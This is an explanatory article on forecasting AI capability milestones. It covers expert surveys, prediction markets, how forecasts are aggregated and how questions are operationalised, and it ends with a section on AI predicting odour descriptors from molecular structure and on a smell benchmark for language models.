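# Forecasting AI milestones in smell, self-sustained operation and social influence: what would count, and why the dates differ

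## What is an AI capability milestone, and who forecasts them?

An AI capability milestone is the first time an AI system does a specified thing, an event that people can forecast and later date. One example is beating a top professional at the board game Go, which a program did in March 2016. AI researchers, professional forecasters and amateurs on prediction platforms have forecast dates for well over a hundred others, from folding laundry to proving new theorems.

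Whether AI has reached a milestone in smell, self-sustained operation or social influence depends heavily on how the milestone is stated. If a program is given a molecule's chemical structure and outputs "minty", its user may announce that AI can now describe smells, while a perfumer may object that the program hasn't smelled anything. Or suppose an agent, meaning an AI model that takes a series of actions with tools towards a goal, runs a small online shop for a month and earns more than its computing costs. Its owner might call it self-supporting, but a friend who opened the bank account and twice restarted the server might disagree.

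A real case for social influence is Moltbook, a social network home to more than a million AI agents, which caught the public's attention in late January 2026. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) recounts that security researchers then found exposed databases and activity that people were largely directing. Before that, it was easy to believe that machines had started a culture of their own. People who agree on every fact of the episode can still disagree about whether AI agents set off the craze or people did, using the agents as props.

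### A forecast is a curve

A careful forecaster gives the probability that the milestone will have happened by each future year. Together, these probabilities form the forecast distribution. They start near zero and rise over time, never falling. The median year is when the probability reaches 50%. The 10% and 90% points are the years when it reaches those levels, so the forecaster would be surprised if the milestone had not happened by the 90% point.

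The first big survey of AI researchers shows why a forecast needs more than one date. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reports the survey, which asked in 2016 about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), the point when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The combined forecast gave HLMI a 50% chance of arriving within 45 years, by 2061, but also a 10% chance of arriving within nine years, by 2025, which the 2061 date alone leaves out.

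The distance between one person's 10% and 90% points shows how uncertain that person is, while the distance between different people's lines shows how much they disagree. Ten people who are each sure of a different year can produce the same group line as ten people who share the same wide uncertainty, so readers can't distinguish the two cases from the group line alone. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, used the individual answers from the 2023 survey to separate uncertainty from disagreement. He pooled the questions on automating all tasks and all occupations, and found that the median expert was very uncertain, giving a 20% chance by 2048 and 80% by 2103. The experts also disagreed widely. For 2048, a quarter of them put the chance below 1% and another quarter put it above 60%.

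Published charts often also have a shaded band, which readers easily mistake for one of these. The band usually shows how precisely the survey estimates the average view of the people it sampled. The band around the HLMI forecast was thinner in 2023 than in 2022 because more people had answered. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) states that the respondents' predictions had not converged.

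### Who makes the forecasts

**Surveys of AI researchers.** AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, has run the best-known series. Its *FAQ* lists four rounds, in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. The 2016 round went to everyone who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences the year before, and 352 people replied, 21% of those contacted. The 2023 round covered researchers from six publication venues and drew 2,778 replies, a rate of 15%. Each of its 39 tasks received around 250 estimates. Respondents estimated when a task would become feasible, meaning that one of the best-resourced labs could do it within a year if it chose to.

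The survey respondents know the technology first-hand, and their answers can be compared across years because AI Impacts keeps the wording nearly constant. But they are not practised forecasters, as Grace and colleagues stress, and small changes in wording shift their answers a lot. In 2023, some respondents gave years for set probabilities, while others gave probabilities for set years. The two versions are logically equivalent, but the even-odds date for HLMI was 17 years away in one and 34 in the other, and nobody knows which is closer to the truth. Surveys are also slow, with six years between the first two rounds.

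**Standing panels.** The Forecasting Research Institute surveys its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) every month. The panel includes AI scientists, economists, policy researchers, people from industry, and superforecasters, who are selected for their outstanding record in forecasting tournaments. Members of the public answer too. Because the same people return, a shift in the results can be read as a change of mind rather than a change in who was asked. In April and May 2026, 264 experts and superforecasters rated AI's likely importance by 2040 on the same ten-level scale they had used nine months before. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026).

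The same round asked about artificial general intelligence (AGI), which the institute defined as a commercial system that beats the 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. Experts forecast when more than half of the panellists would *agree* that such a system exists. Their median year was 2050, assuming this happens before 2100, to which the median expert gave an 80% chance. If we treat these medians as one person's forecast, the year by which the overall chance reaches 50% is later, somewhere between 2050 and 2065. Comments under the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* show that the institute once made a mistake on a similar question. It reported forecasts of how many panellists would choose a scenario as probabilities that the scenario would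 happen, and corrected the text after readers objected.

Forecasts also come from prediction platforms and markets. On Metaculus, anyone can submit probabilities and be scored for accuracy. On Manifold, people trade, mostly in play money, on whether something will happen, and the price serves as the probability. Prices can move within hours of a new model's release. Sarma and colleagues consider such platforms well calibrated on short-term, well-specified questions, meaning that events given a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time, but they are more doubtful about distant events. A real-money bet on 2045 ties up funds for two decades, few people trade, and a rich participant can push the price. Every question needs resolution criteria, the written rules that decide whether and when it has come true. Sarma and colleagues suspect that these rules narrow "AGI" to something easier than what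 survey respondents have in mind, which would make the platforms' dates earlier. The Metaculus median for AGI, under the site's own criteria, moved from about 2070 in 2020 to about 2033 in early 2026.

Thin trading can produce inconsistent forecasts. AI Digest's *Timeline of AI forecasts* collects 123 forecasts from the two sites, including separate entries on whether AGI will arrive before each of many years. In late June 2026, the probability was 80% for "before 2039" and 78% for "before 2040". If both entries use the same criteria, the second probability should be at least as high as the first, because any date before 2039 is also before 2040.

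**Individuals who publish dated predictions** can explain their reasoning along with the number and revise both within days of new evidence. In November 2026, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues updated their forecasts in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026) after seeing a new estimate of how much AI is speeding up one lab's research. All of them now think AI that could replace a company's whole human research staff will more likely than not arrive in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown. Previously, even the most bullish of them gave only even odds that it would arrive before 2029. They also warned that they might have made modelling errors because they worked quickly.

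The weak point is that individuals choose their own questions and often mark their own work. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored his essay of March 2025 and conceded that some of its numbers had never been formal forecasts. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, compared events with their scenario of rapid progress and put reality at roughly 65% of the predicted pace. Averaging over single predictions instead of categories of prediction gave 75%. They explained why they preferred the lower figure, but a grader with less scruple could have picked the other. (How accurate the surveys have been is a separate and longer story.)

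These groups overlap more than the labels suggest. Todd, for one, also sits on the LEAP panel.

### From three answers to one curve

No survey respondent draws a curve. Each types three numbers into text boxes, and the analysts do the rest.

Suppose that two invented respondents, Ana and Ben, have to say in how many years some task will be feasible with 10%, 50% and 90% probability. Ana writes 3, 10 and 23. Ben writes 15, 50 and 115. The analysts first turn each trio into a continuous line. They use the gamma distribution, a family of smooth rising curves that start at zero and have two adjustable numbers, one for shape and one for scale. If a person gave probabilities p₁, p₂ and p₃ for times t₁, t₂ and t₃, the computer looks for the gamma curve F with the smallest value of

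(p₁ − F(t₁))² + (p₂ − F(t₂))² + (p₃ − F(t₃))².

They then average the curves vertically. For every future year they take the probability on each respondent's curve, add them up, and divide by the number of respondents:

G(t) = [F₁(t) + F₂(t) + … + Fₙ(t)] / n.

At 20 years, Ana's curve is at about 85% and Ben's is at about 15%. Their average is 50%, so the group's median is 20 years.

| | 10% point | Median | 90% point | Chance within 20 years |
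|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 3 years | 10 years | 23 years | 85% |
| Ben | 15 years | 50 years | 115 years | 15% |
| Average curve | about 5 years | about 20 years | about 90 years | 50% |

Neither Ana nor Ben thinks that 20 years is the even-odds date. Ana thinks the milestone is very likely by then, and Ben thinks it is very unlikely. The average curve is also more spread out, in proportion, than either of theirs. The extra spread comes from their disagreement, but on the average curve it looks like uncertainty.

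Averaging the years fails in real data because some people answer "never", which Grace and colleagues enter as 100,000,000 years. On the 2023 question about automating every occupation, Adamczewski reports a median answer of 70 years for the 50% point and a mean of about 784,000. Ana and Ben's example doesn't show this problem, since averaging their years would give a median of 30, which seems reasonable.

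Averaging probabilities also nearly ignores how extreme a low forecast is. The average of 10% and 1% is 5.5%, and replacing the 1% with 0.1% lowers it only to 5.05%. With the geometric mean of the odds, the same change would lower the result from 3.2% to 1.0%. Adamczewski could not use that method here because so many fitted curves are practically at 0 or 1 in any given year, and a single such value dominates the result. He settled on the median probability in each year, though he rated his confidence that this is an improvement "very low". The median tends to give a steeper group curve, which moves the early dates later and the late dates earlier.

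Fitting a curve to each person's answers also introduces error, because a curve with two adjustable numbers generally cannot pass through three points. One respondent gave a 90% chance within 150 years, but the fitted curve's value at that date was 99.98%, which seriously misrepresents that person's forecast. Across the whole group such errors mostly cancel out, and the aggregate barely changed when Adamczewski switched to curves that pass through all three points.

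### Where the 2016 tasks came from

On 30 March 2016, about five weeks before the first survey opened, Grace (2016) asked the public, on the AI Impacts website, to suggest milestones, meaning concrete tasks that AI could not yet do but might manage before it surpassed humans at everything. She wanted the list to cover a range of AI subfields and to run from nearly possible tasks to very hard ones. She also wanted tasks fairly close to existing, narrow AI projects, so that researchers could think about them easily. The tasks were to relate to specific technical problems, such as learning from a single example, and to large changes in the world, such as replacing all drivers.

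To illustrate the rule about narrow projects, she said that winning a 5-kilometre race on two legs was a good task, but that winning an interpretive dance-off was less good because it would take a broader mixture of skills. One reader asked what was wrong with the dance-off if the list was meant to include hard things. Another suggested also asking when one system could do several of the tasks together, since integration might be the slow part.

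The researchers also interviewed machine-learning specialists to develop the questions, so the call was not the only filter. The 32 tasks in AI Impacts' *Concrete AI tasks for forecasting* (2016) still fit the call's rules, and each is limited in scope and has an end. Eight concern games, including Go, StarCraft, Angry Birds and poker. Many of the others involve translation, speech, images, mathematics or answering questions, fields where researchers already had datasets and scores.

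Self-sustained operation is nearly the opposite of that. It has no natural end, and it combines earning, spending, planning and repair, so it has the same problem as the dance-off. None of the 32 tasks requires it. The list covers social influence through commercial success, with a song good enough for the US Top 40 and a novel or short story good enough for the *New York Times* best-seller list. A reader of the call had proposed a best-selling novel. Other readers proposed calming an angry customer, giving talk therapy to someone with mild depression, and writing a response to a scandal that sways public opinion more than usual. These are closer to what most people mean by influence, but they did not make the list. The platforms have since filled part of the gap. AI Digest has entries on AI models that replicate and survive "in the wild" and on superhuman persuasion.

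No large survey or well-known forecast collection appears to have asked when AI will match people at smelling or at describing smells, though somebody may have opened a small market on the subject. Smell is absent from the 32 tasks of 2016 and from AI Digest's 123 forecasts. The 2023 survey kept the original 32 tasks and added seven, and the additions that Grace and colleagues discuss concern coding, machine-learning research, mathematics and house wiring. Nobody ruled smell out in 2016. The closest suggestion from a reader of the call was freshly cooked food that no one could tell from a professional chef's, and that reader admitted that it failed some of the criteria. HLMI covers smell by implication, since detecting a gas leak by smell is a task. The LEAP panel's definition of AGI presumably excludes smell, because it counts only non-physical work.

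## How is a vague ability turned into a question with a definite answer?

To forecast when AI will be able to cook, forecasters first have to decide what would count as cooking. Operationalisation means turning a vague ability like this into a test that different judges would score the same way. Alan Turing famously attempted this in 1950, when he replaced the question of whether machines can think with a game in which a judge tries to tell a machine from a person by their written answers.

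The forecaster Matthew Barnett did something similar for cooking with his Metaculus question, *Will an AI be able to work as a competent cook*. Manifold reprints the rules for traders who bet on how Metaculus will settle it. The answer is yes if, before 2030, someone publicly and credibly demonstrates a robot that can cook in at least three kitchens it did not see in training. The robot must prepare at least twenty dishes from an ordinary cookbook, each with three or more ingredients and some real preparation, so microwaving things on a plate does not count. It may fail at no more than 1% of dishes and take no more than 130% of a professional cook's average time. It gets up to a week to learn where things are and how to use them. When 302 people had answered on Metaculus, their median forecast was 26%.

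### What the writer has to settle

Question writers face much the same choices whatever the ability, and a judge has to fill in anything they leave out.

One choice is which system counts. Barnett wants a single robot. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), which reports a 2019 survey of machine-learning researchers, defines human-level machine intelligence by what machines can do "collectively", so a group of specialised systems would qualify. With software, the usual difficulty is whether to test a model alone or with its tools. Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, favour testing the whole system, partly because companies often don't disclose how its parts fit together. They concede that the same model then seems more intelligent when someone builds better software around it, much as a person might with a calculator.

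The writer also has to choose which humans to compare the system with. Aguilera Briones (2026) points out in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* that the phrase "better than the average human" leaves open which humans, at which tasks and under what conditions. Burnell and colleagues would use a representative sample of adults who have finished secondary school. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) describes a scale that uses skilled adults instead, with "competent" at their 50th percentile and "expert" at their 90th. The choice matters for a trade like plumbing, where a system could beat nine adults in ten and still be worse than almost every plumber. The 2019 survey compared machines with the median person paid to do the task *in 2019*. Fixing the year keeps the standard from rising as workers start to use AI.

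Barnett compares the robot's speed with a professional's, but its food only has to be edible and recognisable as the intended dish. A robot that makes bland risotto quickly enough would pass, which is arguably a low bar for a "competent cook".

The rules are also incomplete on human help. A week to learn the kitchen seems fair, since a new human cook would need time too, but the rules don't mention a technician freeing a jammed gripper or a remote operator taking over when the sauce starts to burn. Nicholas Carlini (2024), in *You should forecast the future of AI*, uses a simpler rule for his own questions: the system may search the internet or write and run programs, but it may not receive any human input. Ren and Khoja (2025), in *Predictions on AI (2026–2060)*, are looser about AI-made video games, allowing a little feedback and a few broad suggestions.

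Barnett sets no limit on cost, so a ten-million-dollar robot would count. The HLMI definition requires machines to be cheaper than human workers. For software, a budget matters because money buys more attempts and more computing per attempt. Ren and Khoja allow $100,000 of computing per paper in their question about AI writing top-quality number theory. Ajeya Cotra, who publishes forecasts on her blog Planned Obsolescence, sets the budget at roughly what a human would charge for the task. She doubts the exact figure often matters, because an AI usually either can't do a task at any realistic price or can do it very cheaply. That seems more plausible for software than for robots, whose hardware costs money even when the program is good.

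The writer must also say whether the ability has to be possible, demonstrated or in ordinary use, because these can have very different dates. Suppose a company could build Barnett's cook in 2028, showed it to the public in 2030 and sold it to ordinary households in 2037. His question would resolve "no", although the ability existed in time. The researcher surveys use the earliest stage, and Grace and colleagues told respondents to "think feasibility, not adoption". One reason to ignore use, given in *Defining AI Agents*, is that laws and safety worries can keep a capable system off the market. Ren and Khoja take a middle course on AI-generated films by allowing the system to stay private if someone confirms that it exists.

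Finally, somebody has to judge whether the milestone has been met. Barnett lets Metaculus's administrators decide. Ren and Khoja name one mathematician, Daniel Litt, to judge their number theory question, which makes the standard more consistent but dependent on one person's taste. Written criteria don't remove the need for judgement. In a discussion of *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 expert survey*, one judge thought AI had not yet written a high-school essay that would get high marks. Another was surprised, because this seemed to be a central use of ChatGPT.

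Small edits to the cook question show how much depends on each clause.

| Clause | Barnett's rule | A different rule | What would change |
|---|---|---|---|
| System | One robot | Several machines may share the work | Twenty single-dish machines could pass |
| Place | Three unfamiliar kitchens | The developer's own kitchen | A robot that knows one room by heart could pass |
| Speed | Up to 130% of a professional's time | Up to 300% | Slow, careful robots could pass |
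| Food | Edible and familiar | Diners like it as much as a professional's | The maker of dull risotto would fail |
| Cost | No limit | Cheaper than hiring a cook | An expensive prototype would fail |
| Stage | Public demonstration | Regular use in 10,000 homes | The date could be years later |

Forecasters can disagree widely even when the rules are detailed. On the cook question, Metaculus has shown a range of 12% to 54% around its median. Most of that disagreement is presumably about robots rather than the meaning of "cook".

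### How reliable is reliable enough?

To show with 95% confidence that its failure rate is below Barnett's 1% limit, a robot would have to cook about 300 dishes without a failure, since 0.99³⁰⁰ is about 5%. A robot that spoils one dish in twenty, five times the permitted rate, would still have about a 36% chance (0.95²⁰) of cooking twenty dishes in a row without a failure. The rules don't make clear whether the twenty dishes are a total or a number for each kitchen, but this robot would have about a 5% chance of cooking even sixty without a failure. Barnett doesn't set a number of trials, so the administrators would have to decide how many are enough.

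The required success rate can greatly change a forecast. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026) forecasts that by the end of 2026, AI will succeed half the time at programming tasks that would take a skilled human years or decades, provided they are easy to check and need few new ideas. For 90% success, it forecasts a limit closer to hours or days.

Ren and Khoja wrote a better reliability clause in a narrow question about chess's touch-move rule, which requires a player who deliberately touches a piece to move it if it has a legal move. They asked whether, by the end of 2026, an AI would be able to watch a video of a game and determine "highly reliably" whether a player had broken the rule. They gave this a 40% probability.

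The definition of "highly reliably" has several parts. The public, or testers trying to make the system fail, must first have ample opportunity to look for real games that it gets wrong. The system must miss fewer than 1% of blatant violations. In cases people find ambiguous, it must give a reasonable justification for its decision more than 90% of the time. Overall, it should be about as reliable as a careful human who knows the rules.

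Counting missed violations rather than wrong answers matters because violations are rare. If one game in 200 contains a blatant violation, a useless program that always answers "no violation" would be right about 99.5% of the time, but it would fail the 1% limit on misses. A program that always answers "violation" would never miss one, so the comparison with a careful human has to exclude it. The separate rule for ambiguous cases means the system doesn't have to be certain where people are not. Because testers look for failures, a developer can't pass by choosing easy videos. Somebody still has to judge which violations are blatant, but that is a much smaller decision than whether the system is "reliable".

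### Real work or a refutable claim?

A forecaster can make all these choices carefully and still pick a task that isn't worth asking about. In his 2023 essay *Toward Better AI Milestones*, the software engineer Steve Newman argued that people had repeatedly wanted to know whether AI could do something hard to measure, and had instead tested something easier that goes with it in humans. GPT-4 passed the bar exam, but in Newman's view it lacked the memory, reliable extended reasoning and factual accuracy that practising law requires. In the exam it could draw on a huge amount of training text, and each question, unlike most real clients' problems, came with all the information it needed.

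Newman therefore wanted milestones to be real tasks with economic consequences, which he thought were less likely to have an unexpectedly easy solution. His example was self-driving cars, which had kept falling short of expectations while AI improved quickly on artificial tests, though one example is fairly weak support for a general rule. He also wanted to exclude stunts. A program called Racter met the milestone of "first published book of fiction by a computer" in 1984, but the book interested people mainly because a computer had written it.

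Real tasks have their own problem, which Newman calls self-pollution. He considered measuring the share of open requests on public software projects that an AI could resolve. But once AI can handle a kind of request, people will use it to clear those requests. The remaining ones will be those AI can't do, so its measured success rate will stay near zero however good it gets. The same happens with tasks that involve earning money, because competitors take the easy opportunities. A colleague suggested counting the *closed* requests that AI had resolved without help. That works better, but it measures the combined effect of all available AI tools after the fact and can't test a new model.

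By the end, Newman thought that only two of his milestones met all his conditions: doing laundry in a stranger's house and acing the Putnam, a university mathematics competition. The Putnam is an exam, which is the kind of test he had set out to replace, but exams have the advantage of staying the same when the economy changes.

Carlini found that people with confident opinions about AI tended to state them in ways that nobody could refute. For example, someone will say that AI can never reason rather than that it will never beat a human at Go, or that AI will be as smart as people with PhDs rather than that it will pass Berkeley's PhD qualifying exam. He wanted people to make predictions that could be checked and attach probabilities to them, so that they could later see whether they had been confidently wrong or just guessing. He wrote roughly thirty questions, half asking for a probability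 and half for a range that the respondent was 90% sure would contain the answer.

The numeric ranges exposed overconfidence that vague statements would have hidden, even before any question had resolved. One question was what share of the participants in a programming contest the best AI would beat by 2027. Carlini (2025) found that at most half of the respondents' 90% ranges could contain the answer, whatever it turned out to be. Well-calibrated 90% ranges would contain the answer about nine times in ten, averaged over many questions. A single question could give this result by chance, but Carlini saw similar overconfidence throughout.

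Newman would probably object to the Berkeley exam, which looks a lot like the bar exam. But the two men use questions for different purposes. If someone insists that AI will never pass the exam, a pass proves them wrong, even if it is weak evidence that AI can do research. Someone planning for AI's effect on research needs Newman's kind of milestone and has to accept messier evidence.

### Precise rules can miss the point

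The philosopher Rudolf Carnap spent much of his career replacing vague concepts with exact ones. He wanted each replacement to be similar to the original, but he was willing to give up some similarity when it conflicted with exactness. For example, biologists improved the concept of a fish by excluding whales. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Methodology*, Peter Strawson objected that this changes the subject instead of solving the original problem. Carnap replied that the original problem often came from unclear language.

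Strawson's objection has some force in forecasting, because readers usually see the headline and not the rules. Scott Alexander collected examples from prediction markets in *Mantic Monday* (2026). Polymarket, a betting site, defined an invasion of Venezuela as an offensive meant to establish control over some of its territory. The United States then bombed the country and captured its president, but the market resolved "no". Traders also bet more than $100 million on whether Ukraine's president would wear a suit. That market also resolved "no", after he wore a jacket that, according to one menswear expert, met the technical definition of a suit, though most people wouldn't think of it as one.

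A question's rules can also count events it wasn't meant to cover. *Best practices for question writing* gives the example of a question about deadly incidents in the South China Sea, which was meant to be about military conflict but would have been satisfied by a warship accidentally running over a fishing boat. The answer may also depend on something incidental to the ability. The guide points out that a forecast of when AI will master Angry Birds, one of the tasks in the 2016 survey, may mostly depend on whether anyone competent bothers to enter the yearly contest. Thresholds can mislead too, since AI may be able to do 99.999% of jobs long before it can do 100%, because of a few odd jobs that nobody had in mind.

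Longer rules help, but Alexander doubts that anyone can foresee every case. The alternative is to give the judge more discretion, as Barnett does. This makes it easier to respect the spirit of the question, but forecasters then have to predict how the judge will rule as well as what the robot will do. Platforms differ in how much discretion they accept. *Long list of AI questions* describes the line between questions that can and can't be resolved as "fairly arbitrary", with Metaculus stricter than Manifold.

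Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, recommend asking several questions instead of looking for a perfect one. Each question should be closely related to the outcome people care about but overlap as little as possible with the others. For cooking, someone could combine Barnett's demonstration with a blind tasting and the share of restaurant meals that robots prepare. Robots might do well on one of these for an irrelevant reason, but they are less likely to do so on all three.

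### Easy to specify, easier for AI

Asking several questions doesn't help if they are all biased in the same direction, and Cotra thought hers probably were. When she scored her predictions for the year in August 2026, AI was reaching her milestones faster than she had expected, but she was reluctant to raise her probabilities for much more extreme milestones by the same amount. In Planned Obsolescence (2026), she explained that she had picked the tasks partly because they were easy to specify, and that such tasks are disproportionately easy for AI.

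In January she gave two of the tasks about an 80% chance each of being within AI's reach by the end of the year: solving the hardest problem at that summer's International Mathematical Olympiad, and organising a birthday party for about twenty guests. By August several AI systems had perfect scores at the olympiad, which has official problems and a marking scheme. There is no similar standard for judging a birthday party, and she rated that task "unclear".

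Redwood Research suggests why AI does better on tasks that are easy to check. If a computer can check the result, a company can train its AI on huge numbers of similar tasks and reward the successes. The AI can also check its own work during a task and keep fixing mistakes until the tests pass. The author compared the length of tasks, in human working time, that AI could complete half the time. He roughly estimates that this length was about 20 times greater for tasks that were easy to check and needed few new ideas than for a standard set of test tasks. He had expected a factor of about four.

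The effect is probably weaker for robots. Barnett's question is fairly easy to specify, but a robot can't cook a million practice dinners as easily as a program can run a million tests. The effect may be large for office work. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* (2026) lists the gap between clean and messy work among the four biggest unresolved questions in AGI forecasting. An AI that completes every task on a list of well-specified milestones may still be some way from doing the vaguer work the list was meant to represent.

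### Did the goalposts move?

People who follow AI often complain that sceptics change the test whenever a machine passes it. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) describes the term AGI as "a constantly moving goalpost", because the criteria change as AI masters tasks that people once thought required human intellect. In the usual cycle, as Newman describes it, someone proposes a test that it seems only an intelligent being could pass, and then someone writes a program that passes it. Because people understand how the program works, they decide that the test never required intelligence and propose another.

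The usual reply is that the early tests were poor proxies. People who play chess well can generally reason about other things too, so chess looked like a good test of reasoning. But a chess program turned out to need only a mechanical search through possible moves and some rules of thumb for judging positions. On this view, people lowered their opinion of the machine because they had learned that playing chess well doesn't require general reasoning, not because they wanted to protect human pride.

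When sceptics say that a machine still lacks an ability it seems to have shown, they may be right or they may be moving the goalposts, and the facts about the machine often don't settle which. Aguilera Briones notes that when researchers reported "sparks" of general intelligence in an early frontier model in 2023, people largely agreed about what the model had done but argued about whether it counted as general intelligence. Sceptics have a better case if they can name the missing ability and test it separately, as Newman could with GPT-4's memory. If they only say that the machine doesn't *really* understand, the complaint about goalposts seems fair. Optimists can move the goalposts too. Cotra had predicted that AI would probably not write a publishable paper for a top mathematics journal in 2026. After AI proved a series of new theorems, she felt that her prediction had been "beaten in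 spirit", although critics doubted that AI could explain the results well enough to write the paper.

*A Definition of AGI* proposes to end the argument with a fixed score from 0% to 100%, measured against a well-educated adult. A fixed score stops people from changing the test afterwards, but it doesn't make the test a good proxy for the ability. It would also help if question writers stated in advance what a pass would and wouldn't show. Barnett's rules don't do this, so if a robot passes in 2029, people could still argue about whether it can really cook.

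## Can AI describe how a substance smells?

The claim that AI can describe smells may mean any of three things. A program may predict a molecule's odour descriptors (the words, such as "minty" or "smoky", that people would apply to it) from its structure, even if nobody has ever smelled it. A chatbot may recall from its training text that vanillin smells of vanilla, which requires no chemistry. Or a system may describe a smell freely, and well enough that a person who sniffs the substance recognises it from the description. Programs now predict descriptors about as well as a typical trained person, and chatbots recall many known smells, but hardly anyone has tested whether people can recognise a smell from an AI's description. None of these abilities requires a sensor, so they don't show whether a machine can smell a substance in front of it.

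### Why structure is a poor guide to smell

Smell has no physical scale like wavelength, which largely determines the colour of light, or frequency, which largely determines the pitch of a sound. The nose has some 400 types of receptor, compared with the eye's three types of cone cell for colour. *Accurate prediction of personalized olfactory perception from large-scale chemoinformatic features* explains that one receptor can respond to many molecules and one molecule can activate many receptors. A smell therefore corresponds to a pattern across hundreds of receptor types, which nobody can simply read from a chemical formula.

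Nearly identical molecules can smell quite different. The two forms of carvone are mirror images, with the same atoms joined by the same bonds, yet one smells of spearmint and the other of caraway. *Hierarchies of smell* (Sajan, Sluis and colleagues, 2026) shows that adding a single methyl group (a carbon atom with three hydrogens) to a molecule sometimes leaves its smell unchanged and sometimes removes it. Conversely, molecules with unrelated structures can smell almost alike. Smell can also change with concentration. Grapefruit mercaptan shifts from fruity to sulphurous as its concentration rises, so no single list of descriptors is right for it at every concentration.

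### Predicting descriptors from structure

The first DREAM Olfaction Prediction Challenge was an open contest based on data from 49 people who sniffed 476 substances and rated how strong and how pleasant each smelled, and how well it matched 19 descriptors. According to *DREAMTools*, teams trained their models on 338 of the molecules, and their final scores depended on 69 others. Teams could predict each person's ratings, or the group's average and spread. *More than meets the AI* calls the resulting study the most successful use of machine learning on smell up to then, but considers its correlation of about 0.3 too low. A correlation of 0.3 means the predictions account for only about 9% of the variation in the ratings.

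*A principal odor map unifies diverse tasks in olfactory perception* (Lee, Mayhew and colleagues, 2023) uses a graph neural network, which treats a molecule as a set of points (its atoms) joined by lines (its bonds). Each atom starts with a few numbers for properties such as its element, charge and number of hydrogens. The network repeatedly updates each atom's numbers using those of its neighbours, so that they reflect the surrounding part of the molecule. It then combines them into 256 numbers for the whole molecule and uses these to calculate a score for each smell descriptor. The network learned from about 5,000 molecules in two perfume and flavour databases, which use 138 descriptors. The 256 numbers serve as coordinates on the "map", where molecules that smell alike should be close together even if their structures differ.

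To compare the network with people, Lee and colleagues trained a panel to rate smells on 55 descriptors, with a reference smell for each word. They chose 400 molecules that the network had not seen, diluted them to a similar strength, and had at least 15 panellists rate each one twice. They dropped 77 molecules, mostly because the smell was too weak or the sample was impure. The network's prediction was closer than the median panellist's rating to the panel's mean rating for 53% of the remaining 323 molecules. An older machine-learning method, trained on the same data, was closer for 41%.

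The result is impressive because the panellists could smell the samples, while the network had only the molecules' structures. But with 323 molecules, the 53% has a standard error of nearly three percentage points, so the result is effectively a tie. Lee and colleagues describe the network as "roughly on par" with the median panellist. The network did best on descriptors with a clear chemical cause, such as "garlic", which usually comes from sulphur, and worst on "musk", which at least five different classes of molecule can produce.

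Impure samples complicate the comparison. The panel described one molecule as buttery, but the smell came from traces of diacetyl, a well-known butter odorant. Lee and colleagues estimate that 31.5% of their samples had significant contamination. They checked 50 samples closely and thought that removing the contaminants would have improved the network's performance in six cases and worsened it in six, so contamination probably doesn't bias the comparison much either way.

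A harder test used 41 sets of three molecules. In each set, the two molecules with similar structures smelled less alike than a pair with different structures. The network got this right in half of the sets and the older method in 19%. The results seemed more favourable in an earlier version of the paper, *A Principal Odor Map Unifies Diverse Tasks in Human Olfactory Perception* (Lee, Mayhew and colleagues, 2022), because the panel generally agreed with the network, but in that version the network had picked the sets. Outsiders can't fully repeat the work, since about 45% of the structures in the panel test are secret and some of the researchers have joined Osmo, a company that sells the technology. Other researchers have built an open copy of the network that performs similarly.

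Most things people smell are mixtures, and the map is not guaranteed to work for them. The second DREAM challenge asked teams to predict how similar two mixtures smell. POMMIX, a 2025 model that extends the map to mixtures, reached a correlation of 0.78 with human similarity ratings. Real foods are harder because they can contain hundreds of odorous compounds and few people have rated them systematically. In *Learning Perceptual Geometry of Natural Odor Mixtures from LLM-Derived Descriptors*, Pashakhanloo and Murthy (2026) therefore had a small language model describe the smell of about 1,200 foods from their names. They then trained another model to predict, from the foods' chemical composition, how similar the descriptions would be. On foods it had not seen, its predictions reached a correlation of 0.55, and 0.43 for pairs with no molecule in common. These figures measure agreement with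 a language model's descriptions, so they are only indirect evidence about how foods smell to people.

### Recalling smells from text

General chatbots were trained on a great deal of text about smells. *Benchmark for Assessing Olfactory Perception of Large Language Models* (Makri, Minsky and colleagues, April 2026) introduced 1,010 questions of eight types and tested 21 model configurations on them, some of which were the same model with different amounts of reasoning. The best, Claude Opus 4.6 at its highest reasoning setting, scored 64.4%.

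| Task | Questions | Random guessing | Claude Opus 4.6 | Best of any model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does the molecule smell at all? | 175 | 50% | 92.0% | 92.0% |
| Choose its main descriptor from four | 175 | 25% | 77.7% | 80.0% |
| Which of two molecules smells stronger? | 175 | 50% | 74.9% | 74.9% |
| Which of two smells more pleasant? | 175 | 50% | 74.3% | 74.9% |
| Choose all fitting descriptors from 138 | 100 | – | 38.9% | 42.2% |
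| How similar are two mixtures, on a four-step scale? | 100 | 25% | 26.0% | 35.0% |
| Which smell receptors does the molecule activate? | 80 | – | 51.1% | 52.8% |
| Identify a food or other source from its odour molecules | 30 | 25% | 80.0% | 80.0% |

The overall score is a plain average of the eight tasks, so the 30 questions about identifying sources count as much as the 175 about whether a molecule smells. If every question counted equally, the top score would be about 68%.

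For the two tasks without a guessing rate, Makri and colleagues use the F1 score, which penalises both missing and superfluous answers. For example, the database describes 2,3-dimethylpentanal as "ethereal" and "green". GPT-5 Pro chose eight descriptors, and only "green" matched, giving an F1 of 20%. This score may be a little harsh, because the database lists only the descriptors someone recorded, and a person might well find some of the other seven reasonable.

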